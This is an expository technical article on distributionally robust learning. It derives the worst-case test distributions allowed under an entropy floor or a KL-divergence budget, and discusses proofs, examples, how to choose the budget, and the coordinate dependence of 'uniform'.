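# Worst-case distributions under an entropy or KL budget in distributionally robust learning

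## Background: test distributions, entropy and divergence

Distributionally robust learning is the study of how badly a model can perform when its test inputs follow a different probability distribution from its training inputs. The aim is to bound the error for every test distribution in some set, because the actual one isn't known in advance. The set might contain every distribution whose entropy (a measure of spread) is high enough, or every distribution whose Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence (a measure of discrepancy) from a reference distribution is small enough. For a classifier that is either right or wrong on each input, the worst distribution in such a set has a simple form. In the entropy case, this is because, among all densities that put a given mass on a region, the one that is constant inside the region and constant outside it has the highest entropy.

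Image classifiers show why such a bound is useful. In *Fast and Useful*, Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on all 1.28 million training images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network's accuracy was 76.7% on ImageNet's own validation images and 65.2% on ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs that other researchers collected using the original procedure. Its accuracy was 24.4% on sketches of the same classes, 25.4% on paintings, cartoons and other renditions of 200 of them, and 2.5% on the photographs in ImageNet-A. The ImageNet-A figure overstates the general problem because that set includes only photographs that a ResNet-50 had already misclassified, whereas the sketches were not filtered this way.

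The drop can be smaller, and its size depends on the metric. Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, report results on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. A classifier with ordinary training had an average accuracy of 75.7% on new pictures from cameras in its training data and 71.6% on pictures from other cameras. Its macro F1 score, which gives rare species the same weight as common ones, fell from 47.0 to 31.0, probably because performance dropped mostly on rare species.

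### Risk under a single distribution

Let X be the domain, a bounded set of inputs, and let vol(X) be its volume. A density q on X is a non-negative function that integrates to 1. Its integral over a region is the mass, or probability, that q puts on that region. The uniform distribution u has constant density 1/vol(X). Unlike a probability, a density can exceed 1. For example, the uniform distribution on an interval of length one half has density 2.

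A loss function ℓ(f, x) scores the output of a model f at the input x against the correct label. Zero-one loss is 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one. Log loss, also known as cross-entropy loss, applies to models that output probabilities, and equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.105 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.61, with no ceiling as the probability falls towards zero. The expected risk of f under q is the average loss,

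∫ q(x) ℓ(f, x) dx.

With zero-one loss, expected risk is the error rate. Let E be the error set, the inputs that the classifier labels wrongly. The expected risk under q is then q(E), the mass that q puts on E. Under the uniform distribution u, it is E's share of the domain's volume, which is the uniform risk r. For a fixed classifier, changing the test distribution affects the risk only by changing the mass on E.

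This reasoning assumes that E stays fixed, so it covers only covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the correct label for each input (or the distribution of labels, if labels are noisy) does not. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) gives the example of hospitals whose patients differ in age or background although the relation between symptoms and disease is the same everywhere. As an invented example, suppose a diagnostic model errs on 2% of patients under 70 and 30% of patients over 70. Its error rate is 4.8% in a hospital where a tenth of the patients are over 70 and 16% in one where half are, although the model and the diseases are the same. If the second hospital also defined the disease differently, E would change too, and a bound over input distributions would no longer apply.

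Covariate shift leaves the best possible classifier unchanged in theory, but *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) notes that fitting a model to the old inputs can still give a biased result. When data and model flexibility are limited, training reduces errors mostly where training inputs are common. The standard correction, which *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation* (2026) sets out, weights each training example by the ratio of test density to training density. This requires some knowledge of the test density, and the robust approach is meant for cases where that knowledge is unavailable.

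### Between the average and the worst input

Expected risk under the training distribution is practical because anyone with a held-out validation sample can estimate it, but the guarantee covers only that distribution. The opposite extreme is to require a small loss at the single worst input, which is the maximum of ℓ(f, x) over all x in X. This requirement is nearly useless for zero-one loss, since the maximum is 1 if the classifier makes even one mistake. Loukas and colleagues point out that no learner can in general minimise the maximum loss from observations without seeing every possible input with its label.

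Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) takes a middle course. One chooses a robustness set Q of test distributions and looks for the model with the smallest worst-case expected risk:

min over models f, max over q ∈ Q, of ∫ q(x) ℓ(f, x) dx.

Q is also called the "ambiguity set" or "uncertainty set". Rahimian and Mehrotra (2022), in *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe two extremes. If Q contains only the true distribution, the problem is to minimise expected risk. If Q contains every distribution on the domain, the problem is to protect against the single worst input, because q can put all its mass there.

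Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of the domain by volume. Its risk is 1% under the uniform distribution and 100% at the worst input. If Q contains every density that is at most ten times the uniform density everywhere, the worst distribution in Q puts ten times the uniform density on the whole error set, and the worst-case risk is 10%. Most of the theory concerns this inner maximisation over Q, with the classifier held fixed, and its results depend on which distributions Q contains.

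One way to limit the set of test distributions is to cap their density. Early work in DRO mostly took a different approach and allowed every distribution with a given mean, variance or other moments. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) object in their survey, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, that very different distributions can share the same moments, so such a set always includes some implausible ones. The alternative is to allow only distributions within some radius of a reference distribution, which the user can shrink until only the reference is left. KL divergence is one way to measure this radius. When the reference is uniform, a maximum KL divergence from it is equivalent to a minimum entropy.

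### Entropy

The entropy of a discrete distribution q is the average of −log q(x) under q:

H(q) = −Σ q(x) log q(x).

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A fair coin has entropy log 2, or 0.693 nats. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has entropy 0.325 nats, and a coin with two heads has entropy zero. The uniform distribution on n outcomes has entropy log n, the most that any distribution on n outcomes can have.

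For a density, an integral replaces the sum, and the result is the differential entropy:

H(q) = −∫ q(x) log q(x) dx.

If q has density 1.5 on the left half of the interval from 0 to 1 and 0.5 on the right half, then three quarters of its mass lies on the left, and its entropy is H(q) = −(0.75 log 1.5 + 0.25 log 0.5) = −0.131 nats. The uniform distribution on the same interval has entropy log 1 = 0.

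Unlike discrete entropy, the entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative, because a density q(x) can exceed 1, which makes −log q(x) negative. Shannon (1948) explained in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* that the scale of measurement sets an arbitrary zero, which corresponds to the uniform distribution over one unit of volume. A distribution more confined than that has negative entropy. Suppose the interval above is a metre long. In millimetres its length is 1,000, the uniform distribution has entropy log 1000 = 6.908, and q has entropy 6.777. (Cutting the metre into a thousand equal cells and computing the discrete entropy of q also gives 6.777.) The gap between the two is 0.131 nats in either unit. A condition on entropy therefore makes sense only as a condition on the shortfall below H(u), which does not depend on the units. A non-linear change of coordinates does change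 the shortfall, since it changes which distribution counts as uniform.

### KL divergence and Gibbs' inequality

The KL divergence of q from p is the average, under q, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities:

D(q‖p) = ∫ q(x) log( q(x)/p(x) ) dx,

with a sum in place of the integral for discrete distributions. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced it for the problem of telling statistical populations apart, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*. For the nine-in-ten coin against a fair one it is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2 = 0.368 nats. The other way round, the fair coin against the nine-in-ten coin, it is 0.511. So the divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense, and the order of the arguments matters. In D(q‖p) the test distribution comes first and the reference second.

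If a test distribution q puts any mass where p has none, D(q‖p) is infinite, so no finite budget around p admits q. Unlike differential entropy, KL divergence does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of variables multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio.

When the reference is uniform, log(1/u(x)) is the constant log vol(X), and the definition collapses to

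D(q‖u) = log vol(X) − H(q) = H(u) − H(q).

The coins agree with the discrete version of this, since 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. The entropy floor of Loukas and colleagues, H(q) ≥ H(u) − γ, is therefore equivalent to D(q‖u) ≤ γ, so γ can serve as the budget for both.

Gibbs' inequality, named after the physicist J. Willard Gibbs, is the result that D(q‖p) ≥ 0 for all densities q and p, with equality only when they agree everywhere except perhaps on a set of zero volume. D needs this property to be useful as a measure of discrepancy.

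The proof needs one fact about logarithms, that log t ≤ t − 1 for every t > 0, with equality only at t = 1. To see this, note that t − 1 − log t has derivative 1 − 1/t, which is negative below 1 and positive above it, so the function has its unique minimum at t = 1, where it equals zero. Now let S be the set on which q is positive. If p vanishes on a part of S to which q gives mass, D(q‖p) is infinite and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise put t = p(x)/q(x) and integrate over S:

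−D(q‖p) = ∫ q log(p/q) dx ≤ ∫ q (p/q − 1) dx = ∫ p dx − ∫ q dx = p(S) − 1 ≤ 0.

The last step holds because p puts a total mass of at most 1 on S. If D(q‖p) = 0, both inequalities must be equalities. Equality in the first implies that p = q on S, and equality in the second implies that p has no mass outside S. Since q has no mass there either, p = q everywhere.

Two consequences come at once. Setting p = u gives H(q) ≤ log vol(X), so the uniform distribution has the highest entropy of any density on the domain and is the only one to reach that value. A budget of γ = 0 therefore leaves just one test distribution, u itself. As γ grows without limit, the worst case in the set of Loukas and colleagues tends to the loss at the single worst input. The other consequence comes from splitting the logarithm of the ratio in two:

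H(q) ≤ −∫ q(x) log p(x) dx, for every density p.

The right-hand side is the average log loss from forecasting with p when the data follow q, and the inequality means that no forecast has a lower average loss than q itself. The inequality also helps show that a candidate has the highest entropy in a class, because we can choose any p that makes the right-hand side easy to compute. The proof about densities with a fixed mass on a region works this way.

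### Where the two strands come from

Interest in high-entropy distributions goes back to statistical physics. In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes (1968) set out the principle of maximum entropy, which he had first proposed in 1957. The principle is to choose, among all distributions that fit what one knows, the one with the highest entropy, because it assumes the least beyond that. He traced the procedure to Gibbs's work on thermodynamics and credited Shannon with showing how general it was. One of his examples concerns an impurity atom that can sit at any of n sites in a crystal. If experiments show only that cos(kx) averages 0.3 over the sites x that such atoms occupy, the maximum-entropy distribution is proportional to exp(0.63 cos(kx)). Worst-case distributions under a KL budget have the same exponential form, with the loss in place of the cosine. Jaynes also explained differences in entropy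 by counting outcomes. Over M repetitions of an experiment, the highest-entropy set of frequencies can come about in roughly exp(MΔ) times as many ways as a set whose entropy is lower by Δ nats. For a difference of 0.01 nats over 1,000 trials, that factor is about 22,000. He conceded that for continuous quantities the principle gives different answers in different coordinates, so it must be supplemented by a further principle.

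Robust decision-making developed separately in operations research and economics. In 1958, Herbert Scarf asked how many units a merchant should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known, and answered by maximising profit under the worst demand distribution with those moments. Economists had by then spent decades distinguishing known from unknown probabilities, a distinction Kuhn and colleagues trace to Keynes and Knight in 1921. Daniel Ellsberg made it famous in 1961 with a thought experiment in which many people prefer to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls over an urn whose mixture is unknown. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalised this preference in 1989 in a theory of choice where the decision-maker maximises the smallest expected utility over a set of distributions. Rahimian and Mehrotra credit the later name "distributionally robust optimisation" to Erick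 Delage and Yinyu Ye. Neighbourhoods defined by divergences such as KL entered the field in the 2010s.

Jaynes used entropy to choose one distribution to believe in, whereas an entropy floor defines a set of distributions to guard against. The worst case in that set still solves a maximum-entropy problem, as Jaynes's distribution does. To raise a classifier's error as far as the floor permits, a test distribution must put as much mass as possible on the error set while reducing entropy as little as possible.

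## The highest-entropy density with a fixed mass on a set

Suppose a test distribution puts 30% of its mass on the error set E. Many densities do this. Some spread the 30% over all of E and others concentrate it in a small part, so their entropies differ. An entropy floor can exclude some of these densities and allow others, so it permits a 30% error rate exactly when the highest-entropy density with that mass on E meets the floor. Loukas and colleagues show in a lemma that this density is constant on E and constant off E, usually with two different values.

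### The uniform density on a bounded set

Gibbs' inequality has already shown that the uniform density has the highest entropy on the whole domain. The lemma needs the same fact for E and for the rest of the domain separately. The argument carries over to any bounded set A of positive volume: every density q on A has H(q) ≤ log vol(A), with equality only for the uniform density. (Here and below, "only" ignores changes on a set of zero volume, which affect no probability.)

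Loukas and colleagues treat this fact as well known. *Maximum Entropy Distributions*, a page on DSPRelated.com, derives it for an interval, using a Lagrange multiplier λ for the condition that q integrates to 1. Setting the derivative of −q log q + λq to zero gives log q = λ − 1, so q must be constant. This constant density is the only candidate, and the inequality above confirms that it is a maximum.

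Moving a small mass δ from a place where the density is a to a place where it is b changes the entropy by about δ log(a/b), which is a gain whenever b is smaller than a. Such a move can therefore increase the entropy unless the density is constant.

### The lemma and a proof by splitting

Let E be a subset of X such that both E and X−E have positive volume, and let m be a number from 0 to 1. Among all densities on X with q(E) = m, the one with the highest entropy is

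q*(x) = m/vol(E) for x in E, and (1−m)/vol(X−E) for all other x.

Its entropy is

H(q*) = m log( vol(E)/m ) + (1−m) log( vol(X−E)/(1−m) ),

where a term with zero mass counts as zero.

The proof in Loukas and colleagues' paper divides a density q into two conditional densities. One is q_E = q/m on E, which describes where an input falls given that it falls in E. The other is q_F = q/(1−m) on F = X−E. On E, log q(x) = log m + log q_E(x), so E contributes −m log m + m H(q_E) to the entropy of q. The same calculation for F, added to this, gives

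H(q) = [ −m log m − (1−m) log(1−m) ] + m H(q_E) + (1−m) H(q_F).

The bracket is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability m, so fixing m fixes the bracket. Since the choice of q_E doesn't restrict q_F, we can maximize their entropies separately. The entropy of q_E is at most log vol(E) and the entropy of q_F is at most log vol(F), and uniform densities reach both limits. Substituting these limits gives the entropy in the lemma.

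The discrete version of this identity is older than the lemma. According to *Information Theory*, an article on Encyclopedia.com, Shannon made it one of the requirements that single out his formula for entropy. The requirement is that a lottery be exactly as uncertain as an equivalent lottery drawn in two stages. Here the first stage picks E or F, and the second picks a point inside the chosen set.

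For example, if the domain has volume 1, vol(E) = 0.01 and m = 0.3, the highest-entropy density is 0.3/0.01 = 30 on E and 0.7/0.99 ≈ 0.707 on F, the rest of the domain. The random choice between E and F contributes 0.611 nats to the entropy, the uniform density on E contributes 0.3 log 0.01 = −1.382, and the uniform density on F contributes 0.7 log 0.99 = −0.007. The total is −0.778 nats, compared with 0 for the uniform distribution on the domain, and most of the loss comes from confining 30% of the mass to 1% of the volume.

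A second density puts the same 30% of the mass on one half of E, where its value is 60, and none on the other half. The error rate is still 30%, but the entropy is −0.986 nats, which is 0.3 log 2 ≈ 0.208 lower than the first density's. An entropy floor of −0.8 would admit the first density and exclude the second. Someone who tested only the second might wrongly conclude that the floor rules out a 30% error rate.

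### A second proof, and when the maximiser is unique

Splitting KL divergence instead of entropy gives a shorter proof. Let r = vol(E)/vol(X), the mass that the uniform distribution u puts on E. On E, the ratio q/u equals (m/r) · (q_E/u_E), where u_E is the uniform density on E. The ratio on F splits in the same way. Taking logarithms and averaging under q gives the chain rule for this case:

D(q‖u) = kl(m‖r) + m D(q_E‖u_E) + (1−m) D(q_F‖u_F).

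The first term is the binary KL,

kl(m‖r) = m log(m/r) + (1−m) log( (1−m)/(1−r) ),

and depends only on the two masses. The other two terms are never negative, and both vanish for q*. Since D(q‖u) = H(u) − H(q), the smallest shortfall of entropy at mass m is kl(m‖r), and

H(q*) = H(u) − kl(m‖r).

Loukas and colleagues obtain this formula too, by rearranging the entropy in their lemma.

The chain rule also shows that the maximiser is unique. If m lies strictly between 0 and 1, the last two terms vanish only when q is uniform within each of E and F, so q* is the only maximiser. If m is 0 or 1, the density must be zero on one of the two parts, so the maximiser is again unique. A set E of zero volume is a degenerate case, since no density can give it positive mass.

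A related identity gives the exact cost of choosing some other density. For every q with mass m on E,

D(q‖u) = D(q‖q*) + D(q*‖u), and so H(q*) − H(q) = D(q‖q*).

Csiszár and Shields (2004), in *Information Theory and Statistics*, call this the Pythagorean identity because KL divergence takes the place of squared distance in Pythagoras's theorem. They prove it for distributions on a finite set and for any family of them defined by linear constraints, such as a fixed mass on E. In the example, the density that packs E's mass into half of E is twice q* on that half and equal to q* outside E. Its divergence from q* is therefore 0.3 log 2, which equals the entropy it loses relative to q*.

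### Many cells and overlapping sets

Nothing in either proof depends on there being only two parts. Divide X into cells B₁, …, B_k of positive volume and fix a mass mᵢ on each. The highest-entropy density is mᵢ/vol(Bᵢ) on the cell Bᵢ, and its entropy is

Σ mᵢ log( vol(Bᵢ)/mᵢ ).

When the mass mᵢ of each cell is fixed, the highest-entropy density is constant on each cell. Its entropy is lower than H(u), the entropy of the uniform density, by the discrete KL divergence between the cell masses mᵢ and the cells' shares of the volume. A histogram scaled to total area 1 is an example. It has the highest entropy of all densities that match the share of data in each bin.

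Suppose that in the earlier example a second region fills another 9% of the domain, and the test distribution must give it 30% of the mass too. The remaining 40% is spread over the other 90% of the volume. The densities on the first region, the second region and the rest are then 30, 3.33 and 0.444, and the maximum entropy falls from −0.778 to −1.057 nats. The two-part density gave the second region only 6.4% of the mass, so the new constraint moves the density further from uniform. Adding constraints can never raise the maximum, because it can only remove candidates.

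Csiszár and Shields derive the many-cell result from what they call the lumping property: merging outcomes into cells never increases the KL divergence between two distributions. The divergence stays the same when the ratio of the two distributions is constant within each cell, which is true of the scaled density by construction.

Overlapping sets are harder to handle because fixing the mass on each set doesn't determine the mass of every region they form. The error sets of two classifiers, for instance, usually share some inputs and divide the domain into up to four regions. On a finite set of outcomes, one can scale the distribution to give the first error set its required mass, then scale the result for the second, and keep alternating, since each adjustment generally disturbs the previous one. Csiszár and Shields prove that the sequence converges to the distribution closest to the starting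 one among those that meet both requirements, provided that such a distribution exists. If the starting distribution is uniform, every step keeps the probabilities equal within each region, so they are also equal within each region in the limit.

### Any reference distribution

A KL budget can be centred on any reference distribution p, such as an estimate of the training distribution. Assume p(E) is strictly between 0 and 1, and write p_E and p_F for the conditional distributions of p on E and F. The chain rule becomes

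D(q‖p) = kl(m‖p(E)) + m D(q_E‖p_E) + (1−m) D(q_F‖p_F).

The last two terms vanish when q has the same conditional distributions as p. The closest distribution to p with mass m on E is therefore

q*(x) = p(x) · m/p(E) on E, and p(x) · (1−m)/(1−p(E)) off E.

This multiplies p by one constant on E and another outside E. If one input in E is five times as likely as another under p, it is also five times as likely under q*. When p is uniform, the result reduces to the original lemma.

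Philosophers know the same formula as Jeffrey's rule, after Richard Jeffrey, who proposed it in 1957 for revising beliefs when evidence changes the probability of an event without making it certain. *Updating Subjective Probability* (Diaconis and Zabell, 1982) illustrates it with four equally likely suspects in a theft, a, b, c and d. Evidence raises the probability that the thief is left-handed to 0.8, and only a and b are left-handed. If the evidence bears on nothing else, the probabilities become 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. New evidence then makes the probability that the thief is a woman 0.7, and the women are a and c. Their current probabilities sum to 0.5, so the rule multiplies each by 0.7/0.5, and multiplies those of b and d by 0.3/0.5. The results are 0.56, 0.24, 0.14 and 0.06, so a is still four times as likely as c.

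Jeffrey justified his rule by assuming that the evidence doesn't change the conditional probabilities within each group. Diaconis and Zabell show that minimising KL divergence from the old distribution gives the same answer, and they extend this result from countable sets to general probability spaces. They also show that the same distribution minimises a whole family of divergences built from convex functions, and that it is the only minimiser when the function is strictly convex. If a classifier's loss depends only on whether it is right or wrong, the choice among these strictly convex divergences therefore affects how much mass a given budget can move onto E, but not the relative probabilities within E or outside it.

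Without strict convexity, more than one density can reach the minimum, as happens with variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. In the example with 30% of the mass on E, the density that equals 30 on E and 0.707 elsewhere is at variation distance 0.29 from uniform. A density that equals 59 on half of E, 1 on the other half and 0.707 elsewhere is at the same distance. Both reach the minimum for that mass, but the second has lower entropy, by about 0.182 nats. A variation budget admits both or neither, whereas an entropy floor may admit only the first.

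### From fixed mass to a fixed entropy floor

The lemma fixes the mass on E and maximises entropy. In robust learning, we instead fix the lowest permitted entropy and maximise the mass on E. The same family of densities solves both problems.

Write q*_m for the highest-entropy density with mass m on E. Its entropy is H(u) − kl(m‖r), which peaks at m = r, where q*_m is the uniform distribution itself. Above r it falls steadily, because the derivative of kl(m‖r) with respect to m is

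log( m(1−r) / ((1−m)r) ),

which is positive for every m between r and 1. Let M be the largest m for which q*_m still satisfies the floor H(q) ≥ H(u) − γ. Then q*_M is a permitted test distribution, so the worst-case error is at least M. Conversely, suppose some permitted q had a larger mass m′ on E. By the lemma, q*_m′ has at least as much entropy as q, so it would satisfy the floor too, which contradicts the choice of M. The worst-case error is therefore exactly M.

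In the example, an entropy floor 0.778 nats below H(u) gives M = 0.3. The derivative there is log 42.4 ≈ 3.75, so raising the error rate by one percentage point lowers the entropy by about 0.0375 nats. The argument about moving mass gives the same rate, since the density on E is 42.4 times the density off it.

The worst distribution is unique when M is below 1, because the entropy of q*_M is exactly at the floor and any other density with mass M on E has less entropy. Once the budget exceeds log(1/r), the entropy of the uniform density on E is above the floor. Many other densities with all their mass on E then also meet the floor, including some that are far from uniform there.

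Csiszár's *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems* (1975) gives a way to picture the reversal. It treats the distributions within a given KL divergence of a reference p as a ball. The "tangent hyperplane" at a point q* on the ball's edge is the set of distributions under which the average of log(q*/p) equals D(q*‖p). Here log(q*/p) takes one value on E and another off it, so its average depends only on the mass on E, and the hyperplane is the set of distributions with mass m on E. Growing the ball until it touches this hyperplane solves the fixed-mass problem. Pushing the hyperplane outwards until it is about to leave a fixed ball solves the fixed-budget problem. Both solutions are q*, so the reversal works for any reference p, with kl(m‖p(E)) in place of kl(m‖r).

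To compare classifiers, Loukas and colleagues also need the highest attainable entropy at a fixed m to rise with the volume of E. They justify this by assuming that E is no larger than the rest of the domain, but the condition that matters is r < m. With m = 0.1, for example, enlarging E from 20% to 40% of the domain raises the shortfall from 0.037 to 0.226 nats, although E remains the smaller part. Their conclusion still holds where they use it, because the uniform distribution always satisfies the floor and the worst-case mass is therefore at least r. That mass is above r whenever γ is positive and r lies strictly between 0 and 1.

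The worst distribution is piecewise uniform, with one constant density on E and another on the rest of the domain. Evening out the density within either region raises entropy without changing the error rate. Evening it out across the boundary of E would also raise entropy, but it would lower the error rate, so the density still jumps there. The location of the jump depends on the classifier, so two classifiers with equally large error sets in different places have different worst distributions. The density has two levels because zero-one loss takes only two values. A graded loss such as log loss leads to exponential tilting, where the density rises smoothly with the loss.

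## What an entropy floor admits, and what counts as uniform

The worst distribution changes with the classifier, but the set it comes from depends only on the domain X and the budget γ. Because D(q‖u) = H(u) − H(q), the entropy floor and the KL ball around the uniform distribution u define the same set, Q_γ. Both exclude distributions that have no density, such as a point mass or a distribution on a curve. These put mass on a set of zero volume, so their divergence from u is infinite and, by convention, their entropy is minus infinity.

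The ball with the arguments reversed, D(u‖q) ≤ γ, is a very different set. If q is uniform on half of the domain, D(q‖u) is log 2 but D(u‖q) is infinite, because u puts mass where q has none. If q is 95% uniform and 5% a point mass, D(u‖q) is only 0.051 nats but D(q‖u) is infinite. Under an entropy floor, the test distribution may therefore exclude part of the domain but may not put positive probability on a single input.

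### Mixtures and limits

Any mixture of two permitted test distributions is also permitted. The function −t log t has second derivative −1/t, which is negative, so entropy is concave:

H(λq₁ + (1−λ)q₂) ≥ λH(q₁) + (1−λ)H(q₂) for λ between 0 and 1.

If both entropies on the right are at least H(u) − γ, then the entropy of the mixture is too, so Q_γ is convex. For example, if the patients of every hospital meet the floor, the pooled patients do too. The converse fails. Suppose a hundred hospitals each draw patients uniformly from a different hundredth of the domain. Each hospital has a shortfall of log 100 = 4.61 nats, but if they contribute equal numbers of patients, the pooled distribution is uniform and has no shortfall. With a small γ, Q_γ may therefore contain the pooled distribution but none of the hospitals' distributions.

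Q_γ is also closed under weak convergence, meaning that a weak limit of permitted distributions is itself permitted. A sequence q_n converges weakly to q if the average of every bounded continuous function under q_n converges to its average under q. If Q_γ were not closed, test distributions could approach the worst-case risk without any of them reaching it. Loukas and colleagues also need closedness for a theorem on exchanging the order of the minimum over models and the maximum over distributions.

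The property of entropy that makes Q_γ closed is upper semicontinuity, which means that entropy may jump up in the limit but never down. Their proof states instead that entropy is lower semicontinuous, which is false. Cut the interval from 0 to 1 into 2n equal strips and let q_n have density 2 on every other strip and 0 on the rest. Its entropy is −log 2 for every n. As the strips get narrower, q_n converges weakly to the uniform distribution, whose entropy is 0. The inequality that Loukas and colleagues go on to use is the one that upper semicontinuity supplies, so their conclusion survives. (The proof also writes the floor as H(u) + γ, which no distribution can meet when γ is positive.)

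To show that a weak limit of permitted distributions is permitted, let q_n be permitted distributions that converge weakly to q. Choose a grid over X such that q has no mass on the cell boundaries. Such a grid exists because at most countably many parallel planes can carry positive mass. The mass of each cell under q_n then converges to its mass under q. Merging points into cells never increases KL divergence, so the discrete divergence between the cell masses of q_n and those of u is at most γ for every n. This divergence is continuous in the finitely many cell masses, so it is at most γ for q as well. As the grid gets finer, the discrete divergence of q rises to D(q‖u), a standard result that holds even when D(q‖u) is infinite. Hence D(q‖u) ≤ γ, and q is permitted.

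If X contains its boundary, every sequence of distributions on X has a weakly convergent subsequence. Since Q_γ is also closed, it is compact, so for any continuous loss some permitted distribution attains the worst case.

### The size of the budget

A uniform distribution on a fraction s of the domain's volume has entropy log(s · vol(X)), which is log(1/s) below the maximum. The smallest fraction the entropy floor allows is therefore s = e^(−γ). In a d-dimensional cubic domain, a sub-cube whose side is a fraction c of the full side fills c^d of the volume, so the smallest allowed c is e^(−γ/d).

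| Budget γ (nats) | Smallest share of the volume | Smallest side, d = 10 | Smallest side, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.5% | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 60.7% | 0.951 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 36.8% | 0.905 | 0.990 |
| 2 | 13.5% | 0.819 | 0.980 |
| 5 | 0.67% | 0.607 | 0.951 |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 0.368 | 0.905 |

Halving the side requires γ = d log 2, because the shortfalls of independent coordinates add up. The requirement is 0.693 nats on a line, 6.93 nats in ten dimensions and 543 nats for a 28 by 28 greyscale image, which has 784 dimensions. In any dimension, a budget of 1 nat is enough to confine one coordinate to 37% of its range if the others stay uniform. Confining each of a hundred coordinates to 98% of its range takes about 2 nats.

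The budget limits how concentrated the distribution is overall, but it does not cap the density at any point. Placing 1% of the mass on a millionth of the volume makes the density there 10,000 times the uniform one, yet lowers the entropy only 0.082 nats below that of the uniform distribution. Placing all the mass there lowers it by 13.8 nats. A floor that looks strict can therefore admit a small amount of very concentrated test data.

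For a classifier with uniform risk r, the worst-case risk stays below 1 only if r is below e^(−γ). A budget that admits every half-side sub-cube in ten dimensions therefore gives no guarantee unless the uniform risk is below 1 in 1,024. Loukas and colleagues call this a curse of dimensionality and conclude that γ must stay bounded as the dimension grows. With γ bounded, however, moderate narrowing in every coordinate soon becomes too large a shift to cover, as the last column of the table shows.

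For large γ, the worst-case risk approaches the loss at the single worst input only if the loss comes arbitrarily close to its maximum on a region of positive volume, as it does when the loss is continuous. Zero-one loss can violate this condition. A classifier that errs only at one isolated point has a loss of 1 there, but its worst-case risk is 0 for every finite γ because no density gives the point any mass. An entropy floor is therefore a poor tool for finding such errors. Loukas and colleagues want to describe performance on diverse natural inputs, not on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to cause a mistake.

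### Choosing γ

Loukas and colleagues acknowledge that γ may be hard to define. They count it an advantage that the training strategy they recommend does not depend on γ, though the guarantee does. One could set γ by estimating the smallest fraction of the domain that the test data might fill evenly. If that fraction is a fifth, γ is log 5 = 1.61. In their two-dimensional experiments, they report results for γ = 0.99, which admits a uniform distribution on 37% of the unit square. It also admits a bell curve centred in the square with a standard deviation of 0.15 in each direction, whose entropy shortfall is about 0.97.

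Any such choice of γ depends on where the domain X ends, so γ and X have to be chosen together. Adding an irrelevant region that doubles the volume of X raises H(u), and therefore the shortfall of every test distribution, by log 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, even though the test data haven't changed.

An analyst could also set the budget from past deployments by estimating the entropy of each earlier test set, finding the largest shortfall and adding a margin. But entropy is hard to estimate. Loukas and colleagues found that the entropy estimators they tried were biased, so they divided the square into 100 by 100 bins and computed the discrete entropy of 10,000 sampled points. This method is also substantially biased, because there are only as many points as bins. Even when the distribution is uniform, some bins receive several points by chance and more than a third receive none. The computed entropy is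 then about 0.57 nats below the true value of log 10,000, an error of more than half of a 0.99-nat budget. Comparing the data with a uniform sample of the same size, instead of with log 10,000, cancels the bias for distributions near uniform.

It may be more informative to compute the smallest budget γ at which the worst-case error reaches a level the user can't accept than to fix γ beforehand. For a classifier with a uniform risk of 1% and an error limit of 10%, this γ is kl(0.1‖0.01) = 0.144 nats, the entropy shortfall of a uniform distribution on 86.6% of the volume. The user must still judge whether shifts of that size are likely.

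### Uniform in which coordinates?

The main objection to an entropy floor is that "uniform" means nothing until somebody has chosen coordinates. Let x be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and suppose that a dataset records y = x² instead. Squaring crowds the values towards zero, so that half of them lie below 0.25. The density of y is 1/(2√y), and its entropy is the average of

log(2√y) = log 2 + log x.

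The average of log x on the interval is −1, so H(y) = log 2 − 1 ≈ −0.307. The same inputs have no entropy gap when described by x and a gap of 0.307 nats when described by y, so a floor with γ = 0.2 admits them in x but excludes them in y.

For a general power, y = x^a, the gap is a − 1 − log a. In image files, for example, light intensity is roughly the stored pixel value raised to the power 2.2, which gives a gap of 0.41 nats per pixel. If all 784 pixels of a small image are independent and uniform in their stored values, the total gap in terms of light intensity is 323 nats. Neither stored value nor light intensity is obviously the right scale.

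In 1889 Joseph Bertrand published a version of the problem that asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. A chord is longer than the side exactly when its midpoint lies within half a radius of the centre. If the distance from the centre to the midpoint is uniform, the probability is 1/2. If the midpoint is uniform over the area of the disc, the square of the distance is uniform, and the probability is 1/4. These two answers differ because of the same change from x to x² as above. Choosing the two ends of the chord uniformly on the circumference gives a third answer, 1/3. When the distance is uniform, the distribution of midpoints has an entropy gap of 0.307 nats relative to the uniform distribution over the disc.

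Jaynes argued that Bertrand's question has a definite answer. It doesn't mention the size or position of the circle, so the answer should stay the same if the circle is slightly larger or slightly to one side, and only a uniform distance has this property. For entropy he proposed a reference measure m and replaced the usual formula with

−∫ q(x) log( q(x)/m(x) ) dx.

If m has total mass 1, the expression equals −D(q‖m), and a floor on it is a KL ball around m. Like any KL divergence, it does not depend on the coordinates, but m still has to be chosen. The principle of maximum entropy cannot supply m, because the calculation needs m as an input. Symmetry was enough to determine m for chords, but the symmetries of photographs (for example, a mirror image of a landscape is about as plausible as the original) leave an enormous number of candidates, and it is hard to see how to choose among them.

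### Data near a low-dimensional surface

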